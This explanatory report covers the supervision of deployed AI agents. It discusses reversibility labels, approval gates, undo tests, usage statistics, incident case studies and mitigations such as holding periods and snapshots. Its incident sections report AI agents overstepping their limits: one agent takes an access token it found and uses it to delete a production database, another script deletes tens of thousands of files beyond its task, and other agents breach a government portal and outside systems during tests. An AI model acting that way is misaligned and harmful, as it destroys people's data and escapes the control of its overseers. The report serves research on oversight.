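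The guard also adds more interruptions in some settings than the overall figure suggests. Its nine extra requests are an increase of less than half a per cent. But 1,112 of the harmless runs were customer-service tasks from a separate benchmark without planted attacks, where the two rules made the same number of requests. In the 97 harmless runs from the benchmark that did include attacks, the guard made 85 requests and the simpler rule made 76, a rise of 12 per cent. In the office chat, the guard made 47 requests instead of 34. That may be acceptable for stopping leaks, but a firm whose agents spend the day in a chat program would notice the increase.

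Even if the 29 cases were independent, a system that caught all of them could still have a true miss rate of almost one in ten. The replay also didn't show whether asking for approval would prevent harm, because nobody answered the requests. If people approved 55 per cent of them, as they did with the ordinary prompt in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, about 16 of the 29 harmful calls would still have gone ahead.

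The classes did little to reduce the number of requests. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request. Waghmare and Sufi also tried exempting additions to private files when a saved copy existed, but this removed one request from the harmless runs, because almost all the eligible additions happened in runs with planted attacks.

### When an undo erases a colleague's work

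Waghmare and Sufi tested recovery by running undo procedures on small files, code repositories, databases and web pages that they had prepared. A recurring problem was that someone else might have changed the same thing after the agent did.

Suppose a firm keeps its payment terms and the name of its accounts contact in one file. An AI agent enters the wrong terms at 10:00, a colleague updates the contact at 14:00, and the bookkeeper finds the agent's mistake that evening.

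| | Payment terms | Contact |
|---|---|---|
| Saved copy from 09:59 | 30 days | Anna |
| After the agent's edit at 10:00 | 3 days | Anna |
| After the colleague's edit at 14:00 | 3 days | Ben |
| After restoring the saved copy | 30 days | Anna |
| After a three-way merge | 30 days | Ben |

Restoring the saved copy returns the file to exactly how it was before the agent changed it. This corrects the terms but erases the colleague's work and brings back the wrong contact. The agent in the toy restaurant made a similar mistake by treating someone else's change as a departure from the starting state.

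A three-way merge can undo an agent's edit to a file without losing changes that others made later. The software compares the copy saved before the edit with the agent's version to find what the agent changed, and the agent's version with the current file to find what others have changed since. It then reverses only the agent's changes. If the two sets of changes overlap, it stops and leaves the decision to a person. A simpler safeguard is to restore the saved copy only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit.

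In the tests, restoring the whole file always erased any later work. The merge kept a colleague's edit to a different paragraph in all four test files, and stopped in all four when the edit was on the same line. The simple guard stopped in both cases, which protected the colleague's work but left the agent's error in place.

How often this matters depends on how long the supervisor takes. If colleagues edit a file at random, r times an hour on average, the chance that nobody has touched it after h hours is

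e<sup>−rh</sup>.

If a shared file is edited once every four hours on average, a supervisor who responds after half an hour finds it untouched 88 per cent of the time. After the bookkeeper's 9.5 hours, that falls to 9 per cent. If only one edit in twenty touches the same line as the agent's, an automatic merge would still work about 89 per cent of the time after 9.5 hours. Being able to merge edits to a shared file may therefore help a slow supervisor more than keeping snapshots for longer.

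But a merge detects a conflict only when edits overlap in the text. If the colleague had read "3 days" and added a paragraph saying that reminders go out on day four, the merged file would contain both the 30-day promise to customers and the day-four reminders.

### Undoing changes to code, databases and drafts

Git, the standard system for tracking versions of code, records each new version as a commit. The registry lists the tool that makes commits as restorable, because a reset command can move the project back by one version. The reset worked in an ordinary case. When another contributor had made a commit after the agent's, however, it removed that commit from the project's current history and left the agent's in place. The contributor's file stayed on the disk, so the work was not lost. In another test, the agent committed while someone was halfway through merging two versions of the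 project. The reset restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was under way.

The database tests used a small system called SQLite. In one case, the agent created a table, a colleague added a row, and the undo deleted the table along with the colleague's row. The database then matched its starting state exactly, so a check that only compared the two states would have counted the undo as a success. A test of an undo should therefore also check that later work survived.

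In another SQLite test, the testers found a way to reverse an action in R4. The tool that changes rows makes each change permanent immediately, so the database's rollback command could not undo it. But if the testers had saved the old values first, they could write them back as long as the row still held the agent's value. If someone had changed the row since, the newer value stayed. A supervisor with saved values could therefore reverse a nominally irreversible change the next day, provided no outsider had used the wrong value. Several newer systems save such copies automatically.

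Waghmare and Sufi also closed browser tabs that contained half-written text and then reopened them with the browser's own command.

| What the tab contained | Chromium and Firefox | Safari |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, nothing saved | All the text returns | Nothing returns |
| Plain text box, page saves every change | All the text returns | All the text returns |
| Plain text box, page saved only the first edit | All the text returns | Only the first edit returns |
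| Editor with formatting, nothing saved | Nothing returns | Nothing returns |

"Close tab" can therefore be harmless or destructive, depending on how the website stores drafts. The registry puts it in R3 and the reviewer chose R4, but no single class fits every cell in the table. The test method may partly explain the difference between browsers, because the testers operated Safari through its normal windows and the other two through automation.

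These experiments show how particular undo procedures can fail, but not how often. Waghmare and Sufi picked the cases to test specific claims, and usually tried only two versions of each. Every later edit was also complete before the undo began, so the experiments did not cover the harder case where a colleague is still typing when the restore starts.

### The same action under other schemes

Different schemes can put the same action in different classes. The clearest case is a message with a mistake in it. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the message, while Zhai and colleagues count a sent e-mail as compensable.

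Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) built TaskVM, software for supervising agents that operate ordinary applications by clicking and typing. In *Task-State Governance*, they divide actions into reversible, compensatable and irreversible, and define compensatable with the example of a wrong notification followed by a cancellation message. But in one task of their user study, the agent sends a message that the weekly meeting has moved to Thursday, and the study's instructions treat that message as irreversible.

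| Action | Waghmare and Sufi | Zhai and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a wrong message | Irreversible if it goes to outsiders | Compensable | Compensatable by definition, irreversible in the study |
| Fetch a web page | No effect, or irreversible if it might leak data | No effect | No example |
| Create something new | Compensable (a database table) | Reversible (a file) | No example |
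| Delete the only copy | Irreversible | Irreversible | Irreversible |

The schemes differ because they count different things as the effect. Zhai and colleagues want the agent to reach a result that the user will accept after changing the instructions, so a correction is enough. Waghmare and Sufi count what the reader has learned as part of the effect, and a correction can't remove that. In the user study, the test was apparently whether the application could take the message back. A correction can repair a wrong meeting time but not the disclosure of the salary list, so any single label for "send message" will be wrong for one of them.

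New files and tables differ for a smaller reason. Deleting a new file seems to undo its creation exactly, whereas SQLite can leave an empty internal table behind after the agent's table is deleted. Whatever the label, neither deletion is safe if a colleague has added something to the file or table in the meantime.

Zhai and colleagues also define their safest class too broadly. They describe it as actions that change nothing, but their formula requires only that doing an action twice has the same result as doing it once, which is true of deleting a file.

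### Scores for whole tasks

A supervisor may want to rate a whole task instead of a single action. Zhai and colleagues define the reversibility ratio as

ρ = (tools with no effect or an exact undo) / (all tools available for the task).

An agent with nine safe tools and one that sends payments has a ratio (ρ) of 0.9, whether it makes one payment a year or fifty a day. Zhai and colleagues claim that a run of n actions will contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ)n that cannot be undone without some loss, which is at least ten in 100 for this agent. This holds only if risky tools make up at least as large a share of the agent's actions as of its tool list. If the agent reads 99 documents and makes one payment, only one action is of this kind. The loss also occurs only if an action turns out to be wrong.

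Their experiments also give the ratio limited support. Agents built on real language models used simulated tools to plan events or trips, and an instruction changed partway through each run. The method under test goes back to just before the first action that conflicts with the new instruction, compensates for that action and those after it, and continues from there. It discarded 0.8 completed steps per run, while starting again discarded 11.4, and the results were about equally good.

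With only reversible tools, the method scored 3.70 out of 5, against 3.89 for an agent that knew the final instructions from the start. When the ratio of reversible tools was 0.75, the scores were 3.06 and 3.83, and at 0.25 they were 2.92 and 3.36. Having some tools that are hard to undo clearly made adaptation harder, but adding more of them did not widen the gap.

Delay had a more consistent effect. In a separate test that also simulated the language model, changing the instruction just after the first hard-to-undo action led to about half a step of discarded work, compared with about two steps when the change came after all such actions were complete. Both tests used simulated tools, so the results do not show whether a real hotel would accept the cancellation.

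*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores a sequence of actions by its least reversible step. People who know the tools rate how well the agent could undo each step, from 0 to 1, and the software blocks the sequence if the lowest rating is below 0.8. A single irreversible payment therefore blocks an otherwise harmless sequence.

The minimum score doesn't depend on the number of steps, so ten steps that score 0.9 each pass as easily as one. If 0.9 meant a 90 per cent chance that the undo works, all ten could be undone only about 35 per cent of the time. Krakovna and colleagues objected to older penalties for a similar reason, because those penalties were the same for a hundred broken vases as for one.

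Blocking actions can also lower task performance. Kang and colleagues tested their gate with six models on three kinds of customer-service task, and average task scores rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations. The gate helped weaker models with airline bookings but often lowered stronger models' scores. The scores measure completed tasks, so they don't show how much harm the gate prevented.

TaskVM comes closer to testing recovery in use. It restored the protected earlier state in 4 of the 6 trials that required it, while two ordinary agents with no restore command did so in none of 8. Yang and colleagues also showed 37 people recorded runs through TaskVM and through an ordinary chat window. People felt more able to recover from errors with TaskVM, rating their control at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 4.6 for the chat, and they used its rollback 17 times compared with 4. However, the number of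 correct interventions was the same with each interface, at 12 of 35. Clear labels and an undo button may make supervisors more confident without helping them intervene correctly more often.

### What a label leaves open

A reversibility label applies to a call that works as requested. Waghmare and Sufi explicitly exclude malfunctions. The label may also depend on details of the request. For example, a database query that begins with the command for reading can call a function that writes data.

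The registry's classes, like those of Zhai and colleagues, don't specify a deadline for undoing an action. The format has an optional field for this undo window, which is at least as important to a slow supervisor as the class.

An exact undo can come too late to prevent serious harm. If an agent removes the only night nurse from a hospital's internal rota, the ward can restore the file perfectly the next morning, but the patients will have spent the night without a nurse. The edit still meets every requirement for R1, because the agent had the authority, the old version was available and no outsider saw the change.

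Labels can also go out of date during a run. Suppose the agent edits a file at 10:00, when a saved copy exists, and deletes old copies, including that one, at noon to free up space. The edit was correctly labelled restorable at 10:00, but after the deletion nobody can restore the file. A gate requiring human approval for the deletion could prevent this, but only if the reviewer knows that undoing the edit depends on those copies.

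Labels are therefore more useful for deciding which actions need approval than for showing that the others are safe to review later. Before letting an agent act first and report afterwards, a firm would need to test the undo on its own system, after its usual delay before review and after a colleague has made an edit in the meantime.

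## Usage records and incident reports from deployed AI agents

Usage records can show how often deployed agents take irreversible actions, while tool labels and tests of undo procedures show only what agents could do to a firm's data. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, analysed a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers' agents running on the company's Claude models. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as reading a file or sending a message. About 0.8 per cent of the calls, or roughly 8,000, appeared irreversible, and 73 per cent appeared to involve a human in some way.

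### What the count includes

Claude classified the calls, using the agent's instructions and the conversation so far. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading customers' data, so they checked the classifications against internal data where they could. Claude was nearly always right when it judged that nobody was involved, but it sometimes found human involvement where there was none, so the 73 per cent is an upper limit.

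The figure for irreversible calls could be too high or too low, and small errors matter because such calls are rare. If Claude wrongly flagged one in 200 reversible calls as irreversible and missed no irreversible ones, the true share would be 0.3 per cent. If it flagged no reversible calls but missed half the irreversible ones, the true share would be 1.6 per cent.

The count also depends on how "irreversible" is defined. Anthropic gives an e-mail to a customer as an example of an irreversible action, but Zhai and colleagues would call it compensable, so a second message might make up for some of the 8,000 calls. But the count leaves out irreversible effects that build up over several steps, because Anthropic's researchers could not reliably link a customer's requests into whole sessions and had to judge each call in isolation.

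Some of the calls may have had no effect outside a test. Several of the riskiest groups appeared to be security evaluations, and Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered took place.

Agents that make many calls also make up more of the sample. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of it, partly because a coding agent edits files repeatedly to finish one task. Suppose a coding agent makes 9,000 harmless edits and a customer-service agent makes 1,000 calls, 80 of which send e-mails. Irreversible calls are then 0.8 per cent of the combined total but 8 per cent of the customer-service agent's calls.

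The two percentages also don't show how many of the irreversible calls involved a person. About 270,000 calls in the sample had no apparent human involvement, so people might have been involved in all 8,000 irreversible calls or in none of them.

### From one call to a whole run

Agents often make dozens of calls to finish a task. If each call has a probability p of being irreversible, independently of the others, the chance that a run of n calls contains at least one irreversible call is

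1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

With p = 0.008, the chance of at least one irreversible action is 8 per cent in 10 calls, 55 per cent in 100 and 98 per cent in 500. A supervisor who read the log after every 100 calls would find such an action more often than not. The chance in 100 calls would be 26 per cent with a share of 0.3 per cent and 80 per cent with 1.6 per cent, the two alternatives above.

Calls in real runs are not independent, so the average number of irreversible calls per run does not determine how many runs contain one. An agent that answers customers may send one e-mail after another, while an agent that tidies up code may do nothing irreversible all week. Suppose that 100 runs of 100 calls contain 80 irreversible calls in total, an average of 0.8 per run. If these fall at random, about 55 runs contain at least one. That number drops to 1 if a single run sends 80 e-mails, and rises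 to 80 if 80 runs each end by sending one report.

An irreversible call is harmless if it is what the user wanted. At Anthropic's rate of 0.8%, a firm whose agents make 10,000 calls a day would make 80 irreversible ones. If one in 100 of those were wrong, the firm would make about four irreversible mistakes in a five-day week. These mistakes might cluster, since one wrong price in an agent's instructions could spoil every e-mail it sent that day.

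The low share of irreversible calls makes approval gates more practical. At 33 seconds per request, the slower median in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, one person could review the firm's 80 irreversible calls in 44 minutes, whereas reviewing all 10,000 calls would take 92 hours. The firm would still need software to identify those 80 calls before the agent made them.

### Why the tool registry gives a higher figure

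Irreversible tools make up 21.5 per cent of the registry by Waghmare and Sufi, 27 times Anthropic's figure. The two results are compatible because the registry figure is a share of the tools available, while Anthropic's is a share of the calls agents make.

The two figures come from different sets of tools and different kinds of judgement. Ratings in the registry start from the broadest effect a tool can have, whereas Claude judged what a particular call appeared to do. If both figures described the same set of tools, agents would be calling the average irreversible tool about one thirty-fourth as often as the average other tool. A gap that large is plausible between a tool that deletes a database and one that opens a file.

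Other data confirm that a list of available tools is a poor guide to which ones are used. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 MCP tools, found that software-related tools made up 67 per cent of those published but 90 per cent of downloads. Tools for taking actions, rather than for perceiving or reasoning, rose from 27 per cent of downloads in November 2024 to 65 per cent in February 2026. The study could not observe whether agents called the tools after they were downloaded. Many actions are reversible, so the irreversible share may not have risen as fast. Still, Anthropic's figure of 0.8 per cent covers a period that ended in early 2026 and may already be too low.

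The share also depends on the type of work. In the harmless runs that Waghmare and Sufi replayed, mostly customer-service tasks, their rule would have required approval for 22 per cent of calls. That figure includes actions that someone could compensate for or repair with difficulty, so it isn't directly comparable with 0.8 per cent, but it suggests that an agent handling refunds and bookings needs far more approvals than an agent reading code.

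### How closely people watch coding agents

Anthropic can follow whole sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent. At the time of the February study, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for users with 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with about 5 per cent for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic interprets the difference as people moving from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. It acknowledges that experienced users may also be attempting harder tasks, which need more human input.

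A higher interruption rate shows that some people are still paying attention, but not that they catch errors in time, because an interruption may add a forgotten detail rather than stop a deletion halfway. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent). Another 17 per cent came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent when the user already had enough help to continue alone.

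Somebody who waits for an agent to finish its turn can't notice an error until the turn ends. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1 per cent of turns lasted over 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes the previous autumn, although the figure has since fallen somewhat. Among customers' agents, 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 per cent on complex ones.

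More recent figures suggest that approval had become close to automatic. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of permission requests. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93 per cent. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off, and 62 per cent of users had at some point switched them off or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

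The users' 97 per cent approval rate does not by itself prove carelessness, since a perfectly attentive user would approve that share if only 3 per cent of requests deserved refusal. But the same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. A plan is longer and easier to relate to the user's aims than a single command, which may be why people think harder about it.

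Since 14 August, new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have by default used an automated check instead of asking the user for approval each time. The figures for manual approval therefore cover a practice that is becoming less common, and more of the remaining human supervision will happen during or after the work.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental companies, lost its database on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing. It ran into a problem with its login details, found an access token on the user's computer, and used it to delete the storage volume at the cloud provider Railway that held the live database.

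The company's founder, Jer Crane, writing as lifeof_jer, described the deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He wrote that a single call had removed the database and its volume-level backups in nine seconds, and that he had contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. Ten minutes is a fast response for a person, but it is more than 60 times as long as the deletion took.

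Ten minutes would have been enough time to undo the deletion if the agent had used Railway's website. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by Abdelwahab for Railway, explains that people who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to undo it. When a program sent the same request directly to Railway's servers, Railway deleted the volume immediately, with no way to undo it. The agent's token also gave access to the whole account, although Railway offered narrower ones. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs.

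Accounts of what PocketOS recovered differ. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether recovery was possible, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) described the recovery as apparently complete, and Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) attributes the news of the restoration to both Crane and Railway.

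A Decrypt article that globalcommunityweekly reposted as *AI Agent Deletes Startup’s Database In 9 Seconds, Founder Says* reports that PocketOS resumed work from a three-month-old backup and that significant gaps remained. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reports a recovery after two days but also quotes Crane as saying that three months of reservations were gone. Crane's early posts said the latest backup he could recover was three months old, so the reports of lasting gaps may describe the situation before Railway found a newer copy. Later statements from PocketOS and Railway make it more likely that the data was fully recovered.

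All the data was eventually recovered, but the loss in the meantime was serious. During the outage, which lasted about 30 hours, rental companies could not look up their customers' bookings. The data was recoverable because Railway keeps separate off-site disaster backups that the agent could not reach. PocketOS could hardly have relied on those backups when planning, since even Railway could not confirm for more than a day that they would help.

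### 48,000 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a working project in 103 seconds. The evidence is weaker than for PocketOS. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* relies on the developer's Reddit post, which is no longer online. Antipov (2026) notes in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

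According to the developer, the agent's job was to rebuild a "mirror", a copy of the project for trying out changes safely. The existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. The mirror contained 614 Windows directory junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. The new script followed them into the real project and deleted the files there. Its log listed 55,550 deleted files, of which only 7,332 belonged to the old mirror.

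The deletion also damaged the project's local Git history, and the developer had no current copy on another machine. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the contents needed to restore them. The agent told the developer to stop and read its message because it had broken something, but the script had already finished.

A faster supervisor could have saved part of the project. If the script deleted the working files at a steady rate, it removed about 470 a second. Stopping it after ten seconds would have limited the loss to roughly 4,700 files, about a tenth of the total. But the developer expected a cleanup script to delete thousands of files, so a long list of deletions would not have looked alarming at first. A recent copy on another computer would have made the loss reversible, however long the developer took to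 notice.

The developer had also had little warning. InternetUA says that this was the last of 11 tasks and that the first ten had gone well. As with the plant operators' drills, ten successes in a row are weak evidence of reliability.

Both deletions show a limit of classifying calls one at a time. Anyone who did not know about Railway's off-site copies would have classed the PocketOS deletion as irreversible, yet the data was recovered. Deleting an old mirror looks reversible because the agent can build another from the original, but the harm came from what the script did beyond its purpose. A count based on what calls appear to do will miss many accidents of this kind, so 0.8 per cent is not an estimate of how often agents cause irreversible harm.

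### A television series with no backup

In October 2026 the Swedish broadcaster TV4 lost the finished edit of the second series of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. On the first day, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) reported claims by the newspaper Aftonbladet's sources that the production company had let an AI agent into the server and the agent had deleted everything. TV4 confirmed a technical breakdown but said it knew nothing about an agent.

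*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 then investigated and found that human error caused the deletion, a backup had failed, and AI was not involved. Aftonbladet's sources remain anonymous, while TV4 gave its answer under its own name. TV4 has a reputation to protect, but human error and a failed backup on its own side also reflect badly on it. On the present evidence, the loss should not count as an AI incident.

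*Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) dates the loss of the show's files to five weeks before its planned premiere on 22 November. The raw footage survived, so editors could remake the series, but not in five weeks, and TV4 moved the premiere to 2027. Noticing the deletion within a minute would have changed little if the files were already gone. A working backup would have saved the premiere whether a person or an agent had deleted the files.

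### Exposures and slow detection

Other incidents lasted long enough for faster supervision to matter. In March 2026 an AI agent's post on a forum at Meta led to a two-hour data exposure. A supervisor who noticed within ten minutes would have ended it early. With daily checks, it could have lasted up to 24 hours. Even a fast response could not have undone any reading or copying that had already happened.

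The slowest known response was to a breach of an Australian government portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached the portal in June and that the government did not learn of it until September, two to four months later. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

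A daily check by the people responsible for the portal would have been much better, if it had revealed the breach. They could then have closed the route the agent had used and found out what it had seen. Only tighter controls on the portal or the agent could have prevented the first access. The minor effects may owe more to luck than to supervision, because nobody in government could have limited them during those months.

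Anthropic described a different failure in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In four cases, Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and it found no attempt to conceal what they had done.

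Researchers can normally review such a test at leisure, because a simulated company suffers no real losses and they can reset it. The mistaken connection to the internet meant that actions in the test could cause real harm that a reset would not undo. An upload that researchers could have reversed inside the test became public, and other people could download it. Closer monitoring might have stopped a test after its first contact with an outside system, but only a working barrier between the test and the internet could have prevented that contact.

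### What a faster supervisor could have changed

The table lists the speed of each event separately from the remedy that would have worked. "Faster" here means that a person notices within minutes, not that a device blocks the action.

| Case | Clock | Would faster supervision have helped? | What would have prevented or repaired the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS database | Deletion in 9 seconds; founder responded within 10 minutes | No, because deletion was immediate | A narrower token, a delay before deletion, or a backup the company could restore quickly |
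| 48,000 files | Deletion in 103 seconds; warning came afterwards | Only within those 103 seconds, and only for the remaining files | A recent copy on another machine, or no access to the working project |
| Television edit | Loss five weeks before the premiere | Probably not, once the files had gone | A working backup |
| Post on a Meta forum | Exposure for two hours | Yes, by shortening the exposure | Approval before the agent posted |
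| Medicare portal | Breach in June; government told in September | Yes, after the first access | Tighter access controls |
| Tests connected to the internet | Outside systems affected while tests ran | Possibly, after the first contact | Isolation from the internet |

In the three deletions, almost all the damage happened before an ordinary supervisor could act. Responding in ten minutes instead of a day would not have saved any data, but it might have shortened the interim loss by starting recovery sooner. In the two exposures, harm could continue for as long as access stayed open, so each hour cut from the response time reduced the potential harm.

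### Which incidents become public

Like the accident reports, these six cases cannot show how often supervisors prevent harm. If an agent deletes a folder and its user restores it from a backup a minute later, the user has no reason to write about it.

Public collections probably also overrepresent fast incidents, because figures like "nine seconds" and "103 seconds" are startling enough to make headlines. An agent that slowly fills a customer list with wrong addresses may cost a firm just as much without attracting a reporter. A collection of news stories would then make immediate automatic protection look more important than it is relative to better daily checks.

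Some collections come from companies that sell related products. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* gathers 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells data-security software, including a product for supervising agents. This commercial interest does not make the cases false, but they cannot be used to calculate how often agents cause damage, because there is no total number of agent uses to compare them with.

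Incident collections can also preserve errors from early reports. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, lists significant data loss, although PocketOS later recovered its data. In the television story, the mistake was first attributed to an agent and later to a person, so a researcher counting AI incidents from headlines would have included it on 14 October but not on 19 October.

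Companies' internal records can include errors that people stopped. Anthropic keeps a log of misbehaviour by agents that its staff use. One agent, asked to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on a program), deleted branches on the shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic also assembled a test set of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, taken from sessions where an employee refused an action or somebody flagged it later.

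Anthropic says the set is small because each example requires an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody to capture and label it. Actions that nobody recognised as dangerous are missing from this set too. It is still better evidence about supervision than news stories, because it can include refused actions as well as completed ones.

Larger internal reviews also use selected samples. Between May and June 2026, Anthropic re-examined Claude Code sessions that its safety system had flagged, drawn only from users who had agreed to share their data. Anthropic reported that 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Because these sessions had been flagged, the share among all sessions could be far lower.

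To measure how well slow supervision works, a company would have to follow a random sample of all runs from start to finish. For each error, it would need to record when the agent made it, when a person noticed, and whether anyone could still repair the damage. Even then, it would miss errors that stayed hidden until the study was over. Similarly, a list of public incidents compiled in August 2026 would have omitted the Medicare breach, which was at least a month old by then.

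## Trials of delays, snapshots, limits and automatic stops

After the nine-second deletion at PocketOS, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions that programs request. The delay lets a person who checks only once a day cancel a wrong deletion. Other measures make an effect easier to undo, limit how much an agent can do before a person checks, or stop the agent without waiting for a person. Each changes a different part of the time condition, so a measure that works against one kind of error may not work against another.

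### Holding periods and staged releases

A holding period lengthens time-to-harm by delaying every action it covers, whether right or wrong. If one payment in 200 is wrong, the firm delays 199 correct payments for each wrong one it gains time to stop. A hold longer than the supervisor's slowest response adds delay without catching more errors. The agent must not be able to shorten the hold, for example by marking its own payments as urgent.

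Software companies get a similar delay by giving a new version to a small share of users first, which developers call a staged release. Suppose a firm with 200,000 users gives a faulty version to 1 per cent of them for an hour before everyone else receives it, and a supervisor looks at the error reports every 45 minutes. Since 45 is less than 60, the supervisor seems certain to be in time. But if enough reports take 10 minutes to come in, and the supervisor needs another 10 to understand them and stop the release, the response can take

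10 + 45 + 10 = 65 minutes.

If releases start at random times between checks, the supervisor is too late for one faulty release in nine.

| Release plan | Chance that the fault reaches everyone | Average number of users affected |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | 100% | 200,000 |
| 1% for an hour, then everyone | 11% | 24,000 |
| 1% for an hour, 10% for an hour, then everyone | 0% | 4,000 |
| 1% for 70 minutes, then everyone | 0% | 2,000 |

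In the second plan, more than 90% of the average comes from the one release in nine that the supervisor stops too late. Adding a stage helps because a supervisor who is five minutes late then finds 20,000 users affected instead of 200,000. Extending the first stage by ten minutes helps more and delays a good release by less.

A staged release would have suited CrowdStrike's faulty 2024 file, because machines crashed soon after receiving it. If the company had sent it to 1 per cent of customers first, roughly 80,000 machines might have crashed instead of more than eight million.

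Rare faults are harder to catch this way. If a fault affects one user in 1,000, the first 2,000 users will include two affected people on average, and there is a 14 per cent chance that they include none. Two complaints are easy to overlook, yet the fault would affect about 200 people in the full release. A fault that appears only after three hours of use would also get through every plan in the table. A staged release does not protect the users in the first stage, so it is much better suited to faults like a broken button than to one that publishes users' private messages.

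### Limits on amount and rate

A firm that knows its supervisor's longest response time and the loss it can bear can work out how fast the agent may safely act:

maximum rate = tolerable loss / longest response time.

A cap on an agent's actions restricts correct work more when the supervisor is slower. If the firm can tolerate 50 wrong e-mails to customers, a supervisor who checks hourly and responds within 2.5 hours can allow the agent 20 e-mails an hour. With a daily check and a response of up to 25.5 hours, the limit falls to about two an hour, which is too few for a firm that writes to hundreds of customers a day.

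A cap's effect also depends on what it counts. An agent limited to €500 per payment can still send €8,000 in 16 payments, so the firm needs a limit on the total. A limit on the number of deletions would not have helped PocketOS, because one call deleted everything.

A limit on deletions might have helped the developer who lost 48,218 files. The old copy that the agent was supposed to delete contained only 7,332 files. If the system had stopped the script after 8,000 deletions, at least 40,000 of the lost files would have survived, even with nobody watching. The developer would have had to estimate how many files the job should delete, but that is often easier than predicting how the job might go wrong.

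A cap must also act by itself, which Knight Capital's $2 million limit did not.

### Snapshots before destructive actions

Snapshots lengthen the recovery window without changing the time-to-harm. In *PARALLAX*, Fokou (2026) proposes software that automatically takes a snapshot before an agent overwrites or deletes a file, changes a setting or writes to a database. The AI model runs in a process that can only propose actions. A separate process checks each proposal, takes the snapshot and carries out the action. An agent that goes wrong therefore cannot directly destroy its snapshots, whereas the agent at PocketOS deleted the backups along with the database.

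Fokou tested the checking process with 280 attacks, sending harmful requests straight to it as if an attacker had already taken over the model. It blocked 277 (98.9 per cent) with no false alarms, and all 280 under its strictest settings. These figures measure prevention, not recovery. Snapshots are for harmful actions that get through, as three did here, and they help only if the software recognised the action as destructive and copied the right thing. In the 48,000-file case, a snapshot of the folder named in the task would have saved the old mirror but missed the project.

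Storing snapshots doesn't have to cost much if the software saves only what changes. If an agent overwrites 2 gigabytes a day, 30 days of snapshots take up 60 gigabytes, which costs a euro or two a month at typical cloud prices. Copying a whole 300-gigabyte database before each of 100 daily changes would take up 30,000 gigabytes a day.

The loss that occurs before a rollback can matter more than the storage needed for one. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025) describes a faulty code change that the company quickly rolled back. This restored normal service, but requests to one model had been failing more often for about 20 minutes and searches for about 35. Most people could search again, though the rollback would not have helped a firm that needed an answer during those minutes.

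### Compensating steps

Software cannot reverse some effects by restoring an earlier state. *SagaLLM* (2025) applies the saga pattern from databases to groups of AI agents that plan together, pairing each operation T<sub>i</sub> with a compensating operation C<sub>i</sub>. If T<sub>1</sub>, T<sub>2</sub> and T<sub>3</sub> succeed but T<sub>4</sub> fails, the saga runs C<sub>3</sub>, C<sub>2</sub> and C<sub>1</sub>.

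Suppose a firm's agent is arranging a trip. It can cancel the hotel for free and the train for €15, but it cannot return the €900 conference ticket. The firm loses €900 if the agent buys the ticket first and then finds that the train is full, but only €15 if it books the hotel and train first and then finds that the conference has sold out. Putting the irreversible step last costs nothing extra, although the ticket may sell out while the agent books the rest.

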